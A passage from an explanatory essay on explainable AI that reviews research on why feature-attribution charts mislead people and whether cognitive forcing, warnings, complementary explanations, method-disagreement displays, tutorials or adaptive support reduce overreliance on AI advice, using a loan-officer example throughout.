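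No language model could write that sentence from the bars alone, because automatically generated text is only as informative as the calculations behind it. The two loan models described earlier produced the same bars, so text based only on those bars would be the same for both, although the right figure is 20% for one and 35% for the other. To find out which figure is right, the developer has to run the loan model again without the missed payment.

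Nyberg and colleagues did include this kind of information. When two facts interacted, their explanations gave the effect of the first without the second, described what changed when the second was added, and gave the effect of the first with both present. People did better on questions about these interactions whether the explanations used text, pictures or both, so the content may have mattered more than the format.

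The text should also explain why the chart shows what it does. Xuan and colleagues' participants often assumed that the two measurements in a plot were the most important ones, when a single sentence could have told them that the researchers had picked the measurements at random. In a separate paper, Chromik observes that research on explainable AI has mostly concentrated on identifying the likely causes of an output. Predicting what a particular reader will wrongly infer from those causes is a separate task that attribution methods don't perform.

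If the chart and the text both come from the same SHAP values, they will agree even when those values misrepresent the model or the data are wrong. Readers who compare the two can therefore confirm only that the text describes the chart correctly.

All of this makes explanations longer, and some users of the pain app already found the hybrid overwhelming. Szymanski and colleagues suggest showing the essentials first and letting people open the rest. This works well for readers who know they are missing something. A loan officer who feels sure the answer is 35% has no reason to open a note about interactions, so the correction to the most likely mistake needs to be visible from the start.

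## Do warnings, training or forced reflection help?

A correction beside a chart only helps people who read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an online study in which participants often spent little time on the explanations. A designer can leave the explanation unchanged and instead change what people have to do before they accept the AI's advice.

Researchers call forced reflection "cognitive forcing". The idea comes from medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause can stop a doctor from settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. It is meant to interrupt intuitive thinking so that slower analysis can start.

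### Making people think before they accept advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 crowd workers. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and replaced it with one that had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained each with two numbers, the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing the wrong ingredient.

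With one forcing design, people made their own choice first and could revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. With another, they waited 30 seconds, supposedly because the AI was still processing the image. With the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and with no AI at all:

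| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the main source of carbohydrates, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection clearly reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so we can't tell whether deciding first works better than waiting.

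Forcing also didn't improve accuracy across all meals. The AI was wrong for a quarter of them, so the averages in the table imply that, when it was right, people found the main source about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. Forcing seems to have made people somewhat more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. The five-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. But if it is real, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy by about four points had the AI been wrong for only 5% of the meals.

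The experiment measured reliance, not understanding. Someone who chooses first may reject a wrong suggestion because they understood the explanation, or because they don't like changing their mind. The explanations were also lists of numbers rather than charts.

### Who disliked it, and who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings show this clearly only for complexity, which people rated at 2.95 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 2.64 for the ordinary ones. They trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but neither difference was significant, and they found the task equally difficult with both.

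The researchers also found that people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when its AI was wrong. This would probably be true even if forcing had no effect, because people who trust an AI are more likely to follow its mistakes. The finding is still a good reason not to choose a design by its user ratings.

People with a high need for cognition seemed to benefit most. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of completely correct answers, with both ingredients right, from 2% to 11%. Among people with a low need for cognition, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. But both groups became much better at finding the main source of carbohydrates, by 21 and 17 percentage points respectively, so the difference in how much they benefited may be smaller than the researchers' summary suggests.

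Only people with a high need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less. Their lower trust may have been justified, since they caught more of the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter forcing might suit people who don't enjoy thinking hard, because forcing didn't seem to put them off.

### Does forcing work elsewhere?

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. This was clearest among people with a low need for cognition, so stricter designs may not be enough to help them.

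The kind of question people have to answer also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people used an AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and some participants had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Asking how the result would change if the AI altered a key step worked less well, and combining the two kinds of question didn't seem to help. Yet participants considered the questions about changing a step more helpful, misjudging what had helped them much as people misjudge what a chart has taught them.

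Forcing people to reflect takes time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, cites research suggesting that people under time pressure may balance speed and accuracy better if they see the AI's advice before deciding. Frequent interruptions can also backfire, and *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have mostly tested forced reflection in single sessions. A loan officer who starts out answering questions about assumptions carefully may stop reading them after a couple of hundred.

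In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suggest a way to reduce overreliance without interrupting people. In five studies with 731 participants, they found that overreliance depended on the effort and benefits of checking the AI's answer, such as how difficult the explanation was and how much money was at stake. They see cognitive forcing as one way to change this trade-off, and making checking easier is another. For example, the bank could add a button that runs the loan model again without the missed payment, though the officer would still have to choose to use it.

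Forcing people to reflect can't give them information that the system doesn't provide. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that systems designed to force reflection still explain only the machine's recommendation. A loan officer who has to think about the AI's advice to reject an applicant doesn't learn whether a smaller loan would be safer. Evaluative AI, a proposed alternative, would give the officer evidence for and against a decision.

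### Warning people about what is missing

A simpler remedy is to state an explanation's limits. The bank could write beneath the bars, "These numbers do not show what the risk would be without a factor." Liao and Varshney argue that developers are responsible for telling people about the limits of approximate explanations, though they acknowledge that researchers still lack a principled way to identify those limits.

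Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, doubt that warnings are enough. Every explanation leaves out so much that a warning listing all of it would overwhelm people. A warning also doesn't supply the right answer. The loan officer may learn that the bars don't support an answer of 35% and still not know that the correct figure is 20%.

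One proposal is to add a complementary explanation, which supplies information that people are likely to infer wrongly from the first. The designer lists what the first explanation shows and leaves out, then looks for another that fills the most misleading gap. The second explanation should add new information and repeat little of the first, but the two need enough in common for people to connect them.

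For example, a patient might see two explanations of their predicted risk of a heart attack. The first is a chart showing that cholesterol contributed most, from which the patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. The second is a counterfactual showing that lower blood pressure combined with more exercise would be enough to change the prediction. On its own, the counterfactual might suggest that blood pressure and exercise matter most, which the chart corrects.

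This example is not fully convincing. The counterfactual identifies one change that would change the model's prediction, but the patient can't tell from it whether lowering cholesterol alone would do the same. To find out, the designer would have to run the model again with only the cholesterol changed. The patient might also read the counterfactual as medical advice, although it only describes how the prediction would change.

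Xuan and colleagues also propose a measure for choosing the second explanation:

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

The information gain, H(Y) − I(X; Y), is the amount of intelligible information in the second explanation, Y, minus the amount it shares with the first, X. If Y contained 10 units of information and shared 3 with X, the gain would be 7. The researchers don't recommend always choosing the largest gain, because people may be unable to connect two explanations that share nothing.

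The formula is less precise than it looks, because Xuan and colleagues offer only rough ways to measure information, such as counting features or using the length of the explanation. It also measures how much information an explanation adds, but not whether that information is useful. A chart of all the applicants' incomes and a sentence giving the 20% risk might both have a gain of 7, but only the sentence would correct the loan officer.

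The researchers have not yet tested how complementary explanations affect users' understanding, reliance or satisfaction, but they plan to compare them with warnings. Complementary explanations may not help, because people in the researchers' earlier study often misunderstood counterfactual sentences, and a second explanation can't correct the first if people misunderstand it too.

### Showing where explanation methods disagree

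A chart from one attribution method doesn't show that another method might have produced a different chart. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that two methods ranked the features in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated. Seeing this disagreement might make people less inclined to treat one chart as a complete account of the model.

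*Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko, 2026) presents an interface that shows up to three attribution methods side by side. Each feature has a row of cells for low to high values. A red cell means that the value pushes the model towards a given answer, and a blue cell means that it pushes the model away. A square inside each cell shows how many of the model's decision rules use that value to reach the same answer. A large square in a blue cell therefore shows that the attribution method and the model's rules disagree.

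They demonstrated the interface on a model that used nine features of a fishing vessel's track to tell whether the vessel was moving forward, trawling, anchoring, or entering or leaving port. The methods mostly agreed on the effect of speed but not on the effect of the track's curvature. Low curvature counted against forward movement according to TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, but in favour of it according to LIME, the decision rules and another version of SHAP.

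Kathirgamanathan and colleagues side with the majority because a ship moving forward should follow a fairly straight path. That describes how ships move, but the model may have learned something else. They suggest that TreeSHAP may have detected a complex interaction, in which case it could be right about the model. They also propose giving less weight to a method that repeatedly contradicts both the other methods and experts' knowledge, but this could hide an explanation that would have revealed a fault in the model.

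Different explanation methods can agree and still fail to show the same thing. For example, the two loan models with identical bars would also look identical in any other chart that averaged over the interaction in the same way.

The fishing-vessel example is the designers' demonstration of their interface, not a test of whether it helps users understand more. Studies of other explanations give some idea of how people might react. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in a controlled experiment that people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when its explanations were inconsistent. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), people sometimes saw two conflicting explanations, one about a claim's content and one about social information such as the speaker's credibility. Most relied on one to decide, while a few felt stuck.

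Disagreement between charts may therefore make people more cautious without helping them understand the model. This could still be an improvement for lay users, since someone who can't tell which chart is right has good reason not to feel well informed. But a user who picks the chart that matches their expectations may become more confident.

### Teaching people to read the display

A tutorial might prevent basic mistakes in reading a chart, but several of the experiments described earlier gave every participant a tutorial or short guide, so those experiments can't show how much it helped. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* mentions another kind of tutorial that uses selected examples from the training data to teach people how a model behaves before they start work.

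Medicine has more experience with training people to avoid thinking errors. The *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about such errors made fewer mistakes in diagnosing written cases. In another study, training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. In a third, emergency medicine residents reported knowing more about these strategies after training, but an illusion of understanding would inflate that kind of self-report. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that prompting people as they decide improves diagnosis more than teaching them beforehand.

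Progressive disclosure, which Szymanski and colleagues suggested for their pain app, needs less preparation because people see only the essentials at first. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 participants in which larger explanations made people slower and less satisfied. In another, with 70 participants, people performed about as well with a little information as with a lot. These results give some support for short explanations, but neither experiment tested progressive disclosure by letting people start with a short explanation and then ask for more.

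The weakness of optional details is that people have to ask for them. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that people with a low need for cognition seldom requested the AI's help when it was optional, while those with a high need for cognition were more than twice as eager to see it. If the same is true of chart details, the people who open them will mostly be those who would have thought carefully anyway.

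*ViStruct* (2025) presents a system that guides people through a chart without their having to ask for each step. The user supplies a chart and a question, such as which country had the smallest proportion of gold among its medals. The system uses a vision-language model, which can process images and text, to split the question into small steps. It might highlight the gold part of each bar, show how to read its height, compare it with the whole bar, and then compare the countries. Users can change the order of the steps.

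The developers ran the system five times on each of 45 questions from chart-reading tests. It produced correct guidance in 192 of the 225 trials, or 85%. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but a novice given the wrong steps would have trouble noticing.

Twenty reviewers, none of them novices, then rated the system's usefulness for novices at 6.14 out of 7 on average. Twelve were undergraduates who had completed a data visualisation course, and the others were graduate researchers and industry analysts. Many said the steps resembled how they would teach a beginner, which is encouraging, but experts often forget what beginners find hard. A better test would give novices a chart with or without the guidance, then measure how well they read a new chart on their own.

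The questions were also about ordinary charts, not explanations of AI models. Even with a perfect guide to reading the loan chart, the officer could still subtract 25 from 60.

### Matching explanations to expertise

Liao and Varshney suggest choosing explanations by starting with people's questions, though it also seems sensible to give novices and experts different explanations if they make different mistakes. Feature attributions can answer "Why did the model give this output?", while a counterfactual answers "What would have to change to get a different one?" A loan officer who wants to know what would happen without the missed payment should therefore get a counterfactual, or the result of running the model again without it, however much the officer knows about machine learning.

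Buçinca and colleagues tested a more automatic approach in 2026. They first collected data from 142 people who made decisions about prescribing exercise with different kinds of AI support, including a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, and help on request. They then used reinforcement learning, a method that finds which actions lead to the best results over time, to choose the support for each person and question. The choice depended on the AI's uncertainty, the person's estimated knowledge, and their need for cognition.

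In two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people made the most accurate decisions when the system adapted its support to maximise accuracy. This is strong evidence that adaptation can improve decisions. The results for learning, measured with later questions that people answered without AI, were much weaker. The version designed to improve learning beat the version designed for accuracy only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition. The questions tested what people had learned about exercise, not about how the AI worked.

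It is also unclear which traits a system should adapt to. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when an AI was wrong and had low confidence, local explanations reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among people with a high need. Another of their studies, *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (2025), found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the 2021 results, people with a high need for cognition seemed to benefit more from forced reflection. These mixed findings make need for cognition a poor basis for deciding who needs which explanation.

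Adapting explanations to users' expertise should be more promising, but many systems would have to ask people how much they know, and self-ratings did not distinguish journalists from crowd workers or expert data scientists from beginners. If the bank gives a detailed SHAP chart to anyone who claims to understand machine learning, the most overconfident officers will get the chart with the least help.

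Asking people which explanation they prefer, or whether they understood it, doesn't show whether it misled them. People who feel well informed by a misleading chart will ask to keep it, and a system that learns from their ratings will show it to them more often.

The bank could instead ask each officer to predict the risk without the missed payment. Anyone who answered 35% would then see the correct figure and an explanation of the interaction, while those who answered 20% could move on. The question would identify officers who need help without relying on how well they think they understand the chart, and it would force them to think before they saw the answer. But one question tests for only one mistake, and an officer who gets it right may still misunderstand the next applicant's chart.
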